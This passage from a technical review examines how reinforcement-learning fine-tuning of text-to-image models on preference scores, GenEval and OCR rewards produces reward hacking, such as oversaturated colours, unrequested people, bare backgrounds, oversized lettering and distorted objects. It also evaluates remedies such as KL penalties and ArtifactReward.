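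ImageReward is more often used to check models trained on other scores, as Yan and colleagues do. In two of the runs above it failed to detect the problem, rising when HPS v2 training oversaturated FLUX.1-dev's images and rising by 0.37 when PickScore training made Stable Diffusion's images nearly identical. Training on ImageReward would therefore probably do little to prevent either flaw. But these runs don't show that it would cause them, because a score can fail to penalise a flaw without rewarding it.

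### Whether newer scores escape

HPSv3 was trained on more carefully checked comparisons than HPS v2 and uses a much larger network, but training an image generator on it still makes the images worse. Yang and colleagues tuned one copy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on HPSv3 and another on their own DiT-Reward, with the same prompts, sampling settings and KL penalty. Every 60 training steps, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded 2,048 images from each model on a scale from 1 to 10.

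| Average overall grade | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.29 | 6.53 |
| HPSv3 run, steps 60 to 1080 | 7.18 | 6.61 |
| DiT-Reward run, steps 60 to 1080 | 7.41 | 7.02 |

The two judges disagree about whether training on HPSv3 helped. Both gave DiT-Reward's model the higher overall grade at every checkpoint, mainly for visual quality, realism and detail. They graded the HPSv3 model about a tenth of a point higher on average for matching the prompt, and its lead came from the later checkpoints.

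Reward hacking became visible in both runs around step 1020. Faces and objects became stiff and front-facing, invented details piled up, and the images converged on whatever style scored well. Besides their excessive saturation and contrast, images from the HPSv3 run sometimes had implausible shapes. Images from the DiT-Reward run kept their overall structure better, but had muted colours and stray faces.

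DiT-Reward's average score rose from −0.94 to 5.06 during training, and was still rising after the outside grades had peaked. If the scores are taken literally, a 6-point gap between two images means that people would prefer the higher-scoring one more than 99% of the time. But averaged over the run, GPT-5 graded the tuned model only 0.12 points above the base model.

HPSv3 can also favour compositions built around a person. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 for 500 steps. Given a prompt describing only a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball, the tuned model added a person, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score. This one example was chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't indicate how often the model adds unrequested people.

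The same paper's benchmark results are mixed. Training on HPSv3 lowered the model's score on the short prompts of UniGenBench++ from 61.0 to 58.8, but raised it on those of TIIF, another test of prompt following, from 65.3 to 68.8. Much of the TIIF gain came from text written in the images, where the score rose from 45.7 to 62.0. Scores for relations and reasoning each fell by about a point.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, built a preference score called DiNa-LRM from an image generator, as Yang and colleagues did. Most modern generators work on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and convert it to pixels at the end. DiNa-LRM scores the latent directly, after mixing in noise. The mixture is usually 60% image and 40% noise, because DiNa-LRM predicted human choices most accurately at intermediate noise levels. Scoring latents saves memory and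 computation, but Liu, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it may give too little weight to flaws in the final pixels.

Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the reward model DiNa-LRM, with a faster variant of Flow-GRPO, at first raised the held-out PickScore along with the reward. The PickScore later levelled off or even declined. By step 780, the model sometimes inserted people into scenes whose prompts didn't mention any, and it drifted towards anime or illustration when the prompt didn't ask for a realistic image. DiNa-LRM also tends to score an attractive image with small departures from the prompt above a plainer one that follows it exactly.

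The held-out score was a useful warning sign here, unlike in the HPS v2 run. PickScore can therefore help detect some kinds of hacking, but a rising PickScore is poor evidence that none has occurred.

Visible damage appeared after about 160 training steps for HPS v2, 1020 for HPSv3 and DiT-Reward, and at most 780 for DiNa-LRM. These counts aren't a reliable way to rank the scores, because the runs differ in generator, batch size and learning rate. Only the comparison between HPSv3 and DiT-Reward was matched, and the damage appeared at about the same time in both runs.

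### How a taste becomes a style

Annotators may reasonably prefer the more vivid of two parrot pictures, but a generator trained on that preference can also add vivid colour to a pencil sketch, where it doesn't belong. UniGenBench's style category gives some idea of how often this happens, because its prompts request a particular visual form. In a small check by Wang, Li and colleagues, the benchmark's judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the majority of five human annotators on 90% of the style questions.

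In the HPS v2 run, style fell by 8.7 points, more than twice as much as any other category. Kao and colleagues found a similar pattern with other scores, using the newer UniGenBench++ and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

| Training reward | Prompts | Style, before and after | Overall, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | short | 87.6 → 81.2 | 61.0 → 58.8 |
| HPSv3 | long | 91.7 → 82.7 | 64.0 → 62.6 |
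| PickScore | short | 87.6 → 84.8 | 61.0 → 61.0 |
| PickScore | long | 91.7 → 86.7 | 64.0 → 64.4 |

Style fell furthest in three of these four comparisons. In the fourth, HPSv3 on short prompts, grammar (which covers pronouns and negation) fell furthest, by 9.1 points. Training on PickScore left the overall result almost unchanged but made the model less likely to depart from its usual look. TIIF's style score also fell in three of the four corresponding comparisons, but it rose for HPSv3 on short prompts. The style score also improved in the UnifiedReward run.

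Training favors general changes of style because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. Suppose extra saturation adds 0.10 to the score for every prompt, while placing objects correctly adds 0.50 but matters for only one prompt in twenty. Averaged over all prompts, correct placement adds only 0.025, so saturation raises the score four times as much, even though it is unrelated to what users requested.

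In the earlier notation, saturation belongs to $r^{x}(x)$, the part of the score that depends only on the image. This part pushes the generator in the same direction for every prompt, so its effects add up, whereas the prompt-dependent part, $\tilde r(x, c)$, rewards a cup on the left in one group and three dogs in another. GRPO's normalisation strengthens the effect of $r^{x}(x)$, because when all the images in a group match the prompt equally well, differences in colour and finish still produce full-sized advantages.

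Maximising a preference score also exaggerates the annotators' taste. If annotators choose the more vivid of two otherwise equal images 60% of the time, a Bradley–Terry score that learns this correctly gives the vivid image a lead of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. This lead accurately reflects a mild and divided preference, but a generator that maximises the score will make every image vivid, because the vivid version always scores higher. It will never produce the less vivid version, which annotators chose 40% of the time.

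The timing of the reward may also matter. Yan and colleagues describe the early denoising steps as dominated by noise, with stable structure emerging in the middle steps and the late steps mainly affecting local detail. They argue that because standard methods give every step the same reward, the model learns to amplify details in the late steps to raise the score. Their method applies the preference reward only in the middle steps and rewards stability at the end, and they report 8.51% more diversity along with higher reward. The method also adds an explicit incentive for exploration in the middle steps, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from withholding the preference reward from the late steps.

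Unrequested people could appear in a similar way. If a prompt describes a beach and doesn't mention people, an annotator may reasonably prefer the picture with a swimmer in it. A score that learns from many such choices that people improve a picture will then give the same bonus to a hat behind a snowball. Training on preference scores also affects how the people look, for example by sexualising them and making them racially more alike.

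HPSv3, DiT-Reward and DiNa-LRM are built on different networks, but all three were trained on HPDv3, the dataset collected for HPSv3. Training an image generator on each score added people or faces that didn't belong, which suggests that the shared data favours images with people. The differences in colour between images from HPSv3 training and DiT-Reward training must have another source, because both scores were trained on the same mixture of comparisons. Yang and colleagues attribute them to the underlying networks and their earlier training.

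But the three cases have more in common than the data. All the generators belonged to the Stable Diffusion 3.5 family, and the HPSv3 and DiT-Reward runs used training prompts derived from Pick-a-Pic. If many of those prompts ask for people, a generator could learn to draw people everywhere even from a score with no general bias towards them. It would help to separate these explanations if the same generator were trained on the same prompts with scores learned from different annotators, and the unrequested people were then counted.

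## What training on GenEval and OCR accuracy does to images

Training on GenEval or OCR accuracy mostly removes things from a picture, because both rewards leave most of it ungraded, though lettering gets larger. Training on preference scores tends instead to add things, such as stronger colours and people the prompt never mentioned.

### The same score from very different images

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on each reward twice, once with a KL penalty and once without. In the table, the task score is GenEval or OCR accuracy on that task's test prompts. The other rows are scores on DrawBench, a set of varied prompts not used in training.

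| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Base model | GenEval, no penalty | GenEval, penalty | OCR, no penalty | OCR, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | 0.63 (GenEval), 0.59 (OCR) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| DeQA | 4.07 | 2.77 | 4.01 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 0.44 | 1.03 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 5.39 | 4.93 | 5.25 | 5.13 | 5.32 |
| PickScore | 22.34 | 21.16 | 22.37 | 21.79 | 22.44 |
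| UnifiedReward | 3.33 | 2.94 | 3.51 | 3.15 | 3.42 |

The two models trained on GenEval score equally well on it, but their average PickScores differ by 1.21. If two images for the same prompt differed by that much, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people would choose the higher-scoring one 77% of the time. The average PickScores of the two OCR models differ by 0.65, for which the formula predicts 66%. Training without the penalty also lowered the score on DeQA, which rates distortions and damaged textures, by 1.30 for GenEval and 0.41 for OCR.

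The task score can't distinguish the models because many different images get the maximum score. Any picture with four detectable giraffes, for example, gets the same score as any other. When scores tie, the KL penalty favours the model closer to the base model. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective favours the model that still produces good images.

Every held-out score fell below the base model's in both unpenalised runs. In the PickScore run, by contrast, the held-out scores rose while the images converged on a single style. Preference scores are more useful for detecting reward hacking here, probably because their errors have little in common with those of an object detector or a text reader. They also showed the damage on DrawBench, so it had spread well beyond prompts that ask for signs or pairs of objects.

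Runs with the penalty needed more training to reach the same score. Their aesthetic score still fell slightly on both tasks, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge occasional reward hacking on certain prompts. Researchers disagree about whether the penalty prevents the damage or only delays it.

Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, repeated the GenEval experiment and got 0.95 without the penalty and 0.97 with it. They also write that leaving it out caused significant degradation or collapse, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 0.95 unless that score comes from a version saved before the collapse. With their own sampler they used a penalty coefficient of 0.001, a fortieth of the 0.04 that Liu and colleagues used. They report only task scores for these runs, which confirm that GenEval can reach the same level with or without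 the penalty but don't show how the images compare.

### Empty backgrounds and copied objects

Besides bare backgrounds, Liang and colleagues found simplified compositions and recurring structures in images from models trained on GenEval alone. *Flow-OPD* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that converge on monotonous backgrounds and give several objects in the same image identical features. In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.1-dev on GenEval with Flow-GRPO, and its images became almost flat drawings.

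A plain background can raise the reward. If the prompt asks for two trains, a busy rail yard may contain a third in the distance that the detector might count, but an empty field avoids that risk. Extra objects matter for colour and position prompts too, because the partial-credit rule of Liu and colleagues gives no credit for colour or position until the object count is right. Clutter can also spoil the outline that the detector draws around an object, which the colour check relies on.

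But a background can also disappear when losing it doesn't raise the reward. Once all the images in a group have the right objects, they get the same reward and every advantage is zero, so nothing restores scenery that earlier updates have thinned out. The stripes that DanceGRPO left on images didn't raise the reward either. It is unclear how much each cause contributes to the loss of backgrounds, because Liang and colleagues and Fang and colleagues show sample images but don't measure how much an empty background helps the detector.

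Copying an object can raise GenEval's counting score because every object has to clear the detector's confidence threshold. Suppose each of four giraffes has a 90% chance of clearing it, independently of the others. All four then clear it only 66% of the time ($0.9^4$). If the chance for each giraffe rises to 98%, all four clear it 92% of the time. One reliable way to raise that chance is to find a pose that the detector recognises and draw it four times, well spaced, since the detector sometimes puts overlapping animals in one box. A giraffe with its head down behind a bush makes a better picture but is less likely to be counted.

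Fang and colleagues blame the coarse reward. The generator receives one number for the whole image, which doesn't show which giraffe was convincing and which barely passed. That explains why training doesn't correct the copies, but the confidence threshold seems to better explain why they appear.

The flat drawings are more puzzling, because GenEval's detector was trained on photographs and is less reliable on clip art, so simplified pictures should generally score badly. But training favours the pictures that pass this detector, and a clean silhouette in a single colour may score well even if most cartoons don't.

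Indirect evidence suggests that the tuned model's images are unusually easy for the detector. The human study by Kamath and colleagues implies that GenEval wrongly rejected at least 17.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's pictures. On the same benchmark, the tuned Stable Diffusion model has only 5% of its pictures rejected, rightly or wrongly. The tuned model can't be that much better than Gemini at following instructions, because people rejected only 6.9% of Gemini's pictures. Much of the difference must come from how easily this detector recognises the objects. However, the penalised model also scores 0.95, so an image can be easy for the detector without being ugly.

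### Lettering that takes over the picture

Wang, Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on OCR accuracy and found that the words in its images grew larger and straighter until they dominated. In one case, a map became a giant banner, and all the map's detail was lost.

One image had the requested words spelt correctly but at a slant, and the OCR model recognized so little of the text that the reward was only 0.50. A Flow-GRPO image for the same prompt, also spelt correctly, had big upright letters and scored 1.0. The base model's OCR score of 0.58 therefore probably understates how often it spelt the words correctly, and a generator can raise its score without learning to spell by making signs face the viewer.

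Removing other writing from the image can also raise the reward. Suppose the shop behind the "OPEN DAILY" sign has the name CAFE on it. Under the printed formula, those four extra letters add at least four edits out of ten, so even a perfect sign scores at most 0.6. The public scoring code ignores the extra word, but only if the OCR model reads every letter of the target correctly. Under both versions, an image with no other text is safer.

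The way training images are sampled may push letter size up further. The 10-step sampling that Liu and colleagues use in training blurs fine detail and shifts colours. Wang and Yu found that the same sampler also adds more noise at each step than the schedule allows for, which leaves the scored images visibly grainy. Blur and grain probably degrade small lettering most, so training could favour letters larger than the finished 40-step image needs. Wang and Yu's cleaner sampler raised OCR accuracy slightly, from 0.966 to 0.975, but they did not measure letter size, so the effect on it remains a guess.

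Developers of an image editor ran into the same problem. According to the *FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report* (2026), rewards based only on edit distance let models produce oversized characters that are easier for the text reader but blend poorly with the picture. Their replacement adds a second term, which is active only once the text is reasonably correct:

$$\frac{N_{\text{read}}}{N_{\text{ref}}}\sum_i \exp\big(-(d_i + o_i)\big).$$

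Here $N_{\text{read}}$ is the number of characters that the text reader found and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number in the target. $d_i$ is how far character $i$ lies from its place in a reference, and $o_i$ is how much too large it is. A letter in the right place at the right size contributes 1, and the contribution shrinks quickly as the letter moves out of place or becomes too large. The developers report more natural typography. The term is hard to apply to text-to-image training, though, because it needs a reference layout, which a prompt for a jewellery shop window with a decal reading "diamond sale" doesn't provide.

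*TextPecker* (2026) criticises OCR rewards for overlooking missing or spurious strokes and for scoring text with these defects too confidently. If the OCR model recognises an E that is missing part of its middle bar, the image gets full credit for that letter. Large, upright letters are easier to recognise despite such defects, so the reward can approach 1 while the letters are still malformed.

### How early the damage appears

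Liang and colleagues found that reward hacking was more severe with rule-based rewards than with preference scores. They write that it can emerge "very early in training", but don't say at which iteration. Their runs lasted 300 iterations, with four updates in each. For GenEval on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, each iteration also used 3,840 images, so even a small part of a run involves a lot of optimisation.

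Unlike Liu and colleagues, they switched off classifier-free guidance, which lowered the base model's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.20. Their method then raised it to 0.98, but some of the early climb was probably just recovering what guidance normally provides. They also used GenEval's pass-or-fail result as the reward, so the partial-credit rule can't have caused the bare backgrounds.

Wang, Chen and colleagues report results for FLUX.1-dev at particular training steps. They used UnifiedReward to grade images generated from each task's own prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. The table includes their own method, GDRO, which learns from groups of images that the base model generated before training began.

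| FLUX.1-dev | Task score | Match with prompt | Coherence | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCR, base model | 0.58 | 3.26 | 3.76 | 3.26 |
| OCR, Flow-GRPO, step 160 | 0.87 | 3.29 | 3.73 | 3.18 |
| OCR, Flow-GRPO, step 400 | 0.95 | 3.12 | 3.71 | 3.05 |
| OCR, GDRO, step 300 | 0.87 | 3.28 | 3.74 | 3.24 |
| GenEval, base model | 0.62 | 3.30 | 3.62 | 3.24 |
| GenEval, Flow-GRPO, step 680 | 0.85 | 3.44 | 3.53 | 3.11 |
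| GenEval, Flow-GRPO, step 920 | 0.89 | 3.45 | 3.51 | 3.09 |
| GenEval, GDRO, step 700 | 0.85 | 3.43 | 3.57 | 3.16 |

Style had already dropped at the first Flow-GRPO checkpoint on both tasks. On OCR, the first 160 steps raised the reward by 0.29 and lowered style by 0.08. The next 240 steps raised the reward by only 0.08 and lowered style by another 0.12, so style fell about five times as much for each point of reward gained. The images also matched their prompts less well than the base model's did, because the prompts describe a scene as well as the words, and the scene was disappearing.

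On GenEval, by contrast, the images kept matching their prompts better even as they flattened. The prompt "a photo of two trains" doesn't mention the station, so an image that loses it still matches just as well. In Liu and colleagues' unpenalised run, UnifiedReward fell from 3.33 to 2.94, but they computed it on DrawBench. A developer who checks a GenEval-trained model only on GenEval-style prompts can easily miss the problem.

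GDRO reached the same task scores as the earlier Flow-GRPO checkpoints with smaller losses in style and coherence. The differences are small, but they are consistent with the results from runs with and without a penalty. Models can reach the same GenEval or OCR score while losing different amounts of image quality.

To find the turning point, Wang, Chen and colleagues combined the reward $r$ with the average UnifiedReward grade $\hat u$ into a corrected score, $r(\hat u - 3) + 0.2$. For GenEval, $\hat u$ excludes the grade for how well the image matches the prompt. The corrected score began to fall after about 100 GPU hours of Flow-GRPO training on GenEval, while the reward was still rising. Training reached step 680 at about 250 hours. By step 920, the corrected score had fallen back to 0.464, almost the same as the base model's 0.465.

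The exact turning point depends on the 3 subtracted in that formula, and a smaller number would have put it later. On OCR, the average grade fell by only 4% between the base model and step 400, but after subtracting 3 the fall is 31%. Wang, Chen and colleagues say that the corrected score follows the trend of hacking but doesn't measure it precisely.

### How much of the gain is real

At least part of the rise in GenEval scores reflects real improvement. Tuning raised the scores of Liu and colleagues' model from 0.24 to 0.99 on position, from 0.50 to 0.95 on counting and from 0.52 to 0.86 on prompts with two coloured objects. A detector that fails to recognise good objects can't explain most of these gains. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and 3.5 Large, two close relatives of this model, Kamath and colleagues found that people passed 5 to 7 percentage points more images than GenEval did. If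 the gap was similar here, the base model's true accuracy was around 70%. About 25 of the 32 points gained overall would then be real, provided people would also accept the images GenEval now passes.

Liu and colleagues also tested the model on T2I-CompBench++, which has its own prompts and scoring and covers quite different objects and relations.

| T2I-CompBench++ | Base model | Trained on GenEval |
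|---|---|---|
| 2D position | 0.285 | 0.545 |
| 3D position | 0.374 | 0.447 |
| Number of objects | 0.593 | 0.675 |
| Colour | 0.799 | 0.838 |
| Shape | 0.567 | 0.613 |
| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 |
| Non-spatial relations | 0.315 | 0.320 |

The largest gain by far is in 2D position, which GenEval tests directly and which made up the biggest share of the training prompts. Texture, which GenEval doesn't test, fell slightly. Training FLUX.1-dev on HPS v2 had roughly the opposite effect on the older T2I-CompBench, where texture, which HPS v2 can measure, improved and 2D position fell.

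Two further experiments tested the model on objects or counts left out of training. In one, Liu and colleagues trained on 60 kinds of object and tested on 20 others, and the GenEval score rose from 0.64 to 0.90. Much of the gain came from the position score, which rose from 0.26 to 0.84. In the other, the training prompts asked for two, three or four objects and the test prompts for five or six, and accuracy rose from 0.13 to 0.48. The model still fails more than half of these prompts, but it can't have memorised how to arrange five or six objects from training prompts that asked for at most four.

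All of these tests rely on automatic scoring. The tests with unseen objects and larger counts still use GenEval, so a style that suits its detector would raise those scores too, perhaps by a lot when six objects must all clear the confidence threshold. T2I-CompBench++ is stronger evidence because it doesn't reuse GenEval's scoring, although clean, separate objects are presumably easier for any automatic scorer. Liu and colleagues report these tests for the model whose image quality held up but not for the unpenalised model, whose 0.95 might therefore reflect less real ability, or the same ability in worse pictures.

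The skills these models gain are narrow. Fang and colleagues tested the released GenEval and OCR models from Flow-GRPO on each other's tasks. The GenEval model scored 0.65 on OCR, up from the base model's 0.59, and the OCR model scored 0.64 on GenEval, against 0.63. Neither model got worse at the other's task, although Fang and colleagues present these tests as evidence that training on one reward severely damages other abilities. The PickScore model did show a clear loss, dropping to 0.51 on GenEval. The DeQA scores of the GenEval and OCR models, 4.01 and 4.06, match those of the penalised runs, so both were probably trained with the penalty.

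There is no comparable evidence for lettering. GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test prompts of Liu and colleagues, and the same kind of OCR model graded the images from both. Some of the improvement is surely real, since the base FLUX.1-dev model misspelled words that the tuned models got right. The last gains in OCR score are more doubtful, because when people compared Wang, Chen and colleagues' trained models, which scored from 0.87 to 0.95, they mostly judged the text equally accurate.

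## Distorted objects that all the tested scores let through

Preference scores and rule-based rewards change images in different ways, but neither reliably penalizes structural artifacts such as a bent tennis racket or an extra limb. Hong and colleagues trained one generator on several kinds of score and found such artifacts with every reward they tested.

Their generator, Janus-Pro, has versions with one billion and seven billion parameters (1B and 7B). Unlike Stable Diffusion and FLUX, it builds an image as a grid of tokens, each standing for a small patch, and predicts them one after another, as a language model predicts words. A decoder then converts the grid into pixels. GRPO works as before, except that the probability ratio applies to each token instead of each denoising step. Janus-Pro has no denoising sampler, so the sampler noise that complicates training in flow-matching models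 can't cause damage here.

### Training on four rewards

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro separately on HPS, on a reward from the object detector Grounding DINO, on ORM (a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt), and on HPS and the detector together. The training prompts came from *T2I-R1* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which also describes how to turn the detector's output into a reward. For a prompt that places one object relative to another, the reward is

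$$R = 0.6\,R_{\text{spatial}} + 0.4\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}(\text{object } i \text{ detected}).$$

$K$ is the number of objects in the prompt. $R_{\text{spatial}}$ is 1 if the objects are far enough apart in the right direction and 0 if the direction is wrong. For prompts that specify a number, the reward depends on whether the detected count is right. For the remaining prompts, it is the share of objects detected.

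Training lasted about 3,000 steps, and each run mainly improved the scores closest to its own reward. Training on the detector or ORM steadily raised that reward, but HPS, the aesthetic predictor's score and DeQA all fell. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score, but composition and the match with the prompt got worse. The HPS run's metrics began to collapse soon after step 1,200, so Hong and colleagues plot only the earlier part. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier but more moderate gains. PickScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any reward.

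Training with HPS produced the same oversaturated colours as in FLUX images, and training with the detector or ORM produced simple scenes centred on objects. All four rewards left structural artifacts in the images. Hong and colleagues show misshapen rackets, duplicated limbs, overlapping outlines and a human body merged with a bear's head.

### A test with 202 pairs

Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images to check whether existing scores penalise such faults. Each pair contains one image that people judged clean and one they judged distorted, both for the same prompt. A score gets one point for ranking the clean image higher and half a point for a tie. The table includes MANIQA, which predicts general image quality.

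| Score | Clean image higher | Tie | Distorted image higher | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65 |
| Detector reward | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 40 |

With 202 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 43% and 57%, so HPS and DeQA did no better than chance. The aesthetic predictor and MANIQA did worse, so they tended to score the distorted image higher. This result also limits DeQA's use as a held-out score, because a steady DeQA score doesn't rule out malformed objects, although its sharp drop in the GenEval run without a KL penalty is good evidence of damage.

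The detector reward and ORM each gave the clean and distorted images the same score in more than 70% of pairs. When the scores differed, the clean image scored higher about three times out of four. A distortion therefore sometimes lowers an image's reward, but usually has no effect on it.

ImageReward did clearly better than chance, though it ranked the distorted image higher in nearly a third of the pairs. Its annotators had rated each image's fidelity, which may have helped. Hong and colleagues didn't use ImageReward as a training reward, so their experiments don't show whether training with it would reduce artifacts.

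The pair test didn't include PickScore, OCR accuracy or GenEval itself. GenEval uses a different detector and different rules, but it doesn't check shape either, so it would probably also produce many ties. PickScore's results are harder to predict. Wang, Liang and colleagues found distorted bodies in images generated after training on it, which suggests that it doesn't penalise them reliably.

The two images in a pair are separate pictures, so they differ in more than the distortion. For "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS gives the clean image 0.227 and the distorted one 0.290, a gap so large that it probably comes from colour or composition. The images in a GRPO group also vary in colour and composition, so if colour outweighs a malformed object in a score on this test, it is likely to do so in training.

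### Why shape has so little effect on the score

HPS reduces the whole image to one vector, so a small fault may barely change the score. *Diagnose-to-Generate* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of generated images with labelled faults, where the median box around a fault covers about 1,224 pixels, or roughly 35 by 35. If a scorer shrinks an image from 1,024 pixels wide to 224, as CLIP models commonly do, a fault of that size becomes less than 8 pixels wide.

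The captions CLIP learned from are a more likely reason that the scores let through a bear's head on a human body, which size doesn't explain. A caption might mention a man playing tennis but seldom whether his racket is the right shape, so learning to match pictures to captions does little to make CLIP register the shape. Tuning on human choices could help, but only if people made enough of those choices because of malformed objects.

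A detector has to recognise a racket that is blurred, half hidden or seen from an odd angle, so it can also accept one with an impossible shape. For "a photo of a bird above a scissors", the formula awards 0.4 for finding both objects and 0.6 for their position. The clean image and the distorted one both get 1.0 because the formula doesn't score shape.

### A reward for clean images

Hong and colleagues' remedy is ArtifactReward, an extra reward that asks the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is based on the probabilities of the answers "yes" and "no":

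$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\log p_{\text{yes}} - \log p_{\text{no}}}} = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}.$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" 0.6, for example, the image scores 0.75.

Automatic prompt optimisation changes the wording of the question while the model's weights stay fixed. It starts with a one-sentence question and tries it on about 200 labelled images, some clean and some distorted. It then has a language model reflect on the errors, and generates new versions of the question. The versions that lead the model to give the correct labels the highest probability go on to the next round. One optimised prompt contains instructions to look for irregular lighting, odd object placement and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles. It includes a general question about anomalies but doesn't mention limbs or malformed objects.

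ArtifactReward ranked the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, with two ties, an accuracy of 80%. Hong and colleagues don't say whether these pairs are separate from the images used to optimise the prompt. Any overlap would make the 80% too high, although rewording a prompt can't store images the way retraining a model's weights can.

The same vision-language model did much worse in other tests. *ArtifactLens* (Burgess, Abdal and colleagues, 2026) asked it a plain question about images of people from five datasets, and it caught less than 1% of those with anatomical faults. On one dataset, optimising the prompt's wording raised its F1 score, which penalises both missed faults and false alarms, only from 0.07 to 0.10. Adding labelled example images to the prompt instead raised it to 0.45.

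The difference arises partly because the two tests measure different things. Burgess and colleagues count yes-or-no answers, while ArtifactReward only has to give the distorted image a higher probability of "yes" than the clean one. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 8% for the distorted image and 3% for the clean one answers "no" both times but still ranks the pair correctly. GRPO needs only these relative differences.

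### Results on WISE

Hong and colleagues tested the trained models on *WISE* (Niu, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,000 prompts that require background knowledge, such as "Einstein's favorite musical instrument". GPT-4o grades each image for consistency with the prompt's meaning, realism and aesthetic quality. With each grade scaled to run from 0 to 1, the overall score is

$$0.7 \times \text{consistency} + 0.2 \times \text{realism} + 0.1 \times \text{aesthetics}.$$

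In the table, each arrow shows the change from adding ArtifactReward to the training reward. The last row uses the *T2I-R1* mixture of HPS, the detector, ORM and a model that answers questions about images.

| Training reward | 1B realism | 1B overall | 7B realism | 7B overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.355 | 0.278 | 0.547 | 0.469 |
| HPS | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.359 → 0.380 | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.451 → 0.488 |
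| Detector | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.329 → 0.382 | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.469 → 0.494 |
| ORM | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.370 → 0.396 | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.485 → 0.512 |
| HPS and detector | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.379 → 0.401 | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.516 → 0.523 |
| T2I-R1 mixture | 0.495 → 0.558 | 0.392 → 0.404 | 0.593 → 0.645 | 0.516 → 0.535 |

ArtifactReward raised realism and the overall score in all ten comparisons. In the 7B model's HPS run, the overall score rose by 0.037, all of it from realism, because a small rise in consistency and a fall in aesthetics cancelled out. The aesthetic grade fell in every run that included HPS. Hong and colleagues attribute such losses to less exaggerated colour.

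The results without ArtifactReward are harder to explain as simple reward hacking. Training on HPS raised the 1B model's overall score from 0.278 to 0.359, and its realism, consistency and aesthetics all improved. But the 7B model's overall score fell from 0.469 to 0.451. Its aesthetic grade rose from 0.553 to 0.653 while consistency fell from 0.434 to 0.416 and realism from 0.547 to 0.475, as would be expected from reward hacking. Perhaps the 1B model started out so weak that more polished images were better in every respect, while the 7B model was already good enough for training to reduce its realism and consistency.

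It's also unclear how many of the artifacts come from training. Hong and colleagues report that none of the four rewards meaningfully raised the ArtifactReward score during training, so training didn't repair distorted objects, but it may not have created them either.

Another benchmark, EvalAlign, uses a fine-tuned vision-language model to grade how faithful images are to reality. Hong and colleagues found that HPS training lowered this grade slightly, from 0.764 to 0.757 for the 1B model and from 0.869 to 0.854 for the 7B model. Training on the detector raised it slightly, and adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised it much more, to 0.930 and 1.068. The 7B figures for the detector alone and for HPS with the detector are identical to four decimal places, both with and without ArtifactReward, so one set is probably a copying error. These results fit better with faults that the base model already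 had and that the other rewards did not penalize than with Hong and colleagues' description of the artifacts as a deeper form of reward hacking.

### How far to trust the judges

GPT-4o may be unreliable at identifying malformed bodies. In tests by Burgess and colleagues, it detected only 13.5% of the images with anatomical faults when given no labelled examples.

Newer models have similar trouble. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) edited errors into good images and had four leading vision-language models score both versions. When the models scored one image at a time, as GPT-4o does in *WISE*, 32% to 56% of the errors left the score unchanged, depending on the model and the instructions. Violations of physics and common sense were the hardest to catch. When shown both versions together, the models failed to pick the good one in 18% to 36% of cases.

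The gains in realism on *WISE* are too consistent to be chance, but they may partly reflect more natural colour and lighting instead of better-formed objects. ArtifactReward is prompted to assess lighting, and Hong and colleagues found that it reduced oversaturation. ArtifactReward and the *WISE* judge are also both vision-language models that assess realism, so they may share errors. A human comparison of the trained models would be the most direct way to settle this, but Hong and colleagues don't report one.

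ArtifactReward is itself a proxy reward, so a generator could learn to exploit it. False alarms are one likely weakness. *SalArt-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 vision-language models on images that each had one prominent fault. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, flagged 99% of them but correctly identified both the location and the nature of the fault in only 53%. It also flagged half of the ordinary photographs used for comparison. Models with fewer false alarms generally missed more of the real faults. If a reward model often marks normal hands as faulty, a generator can raise its reward by keeping hands out of sight.

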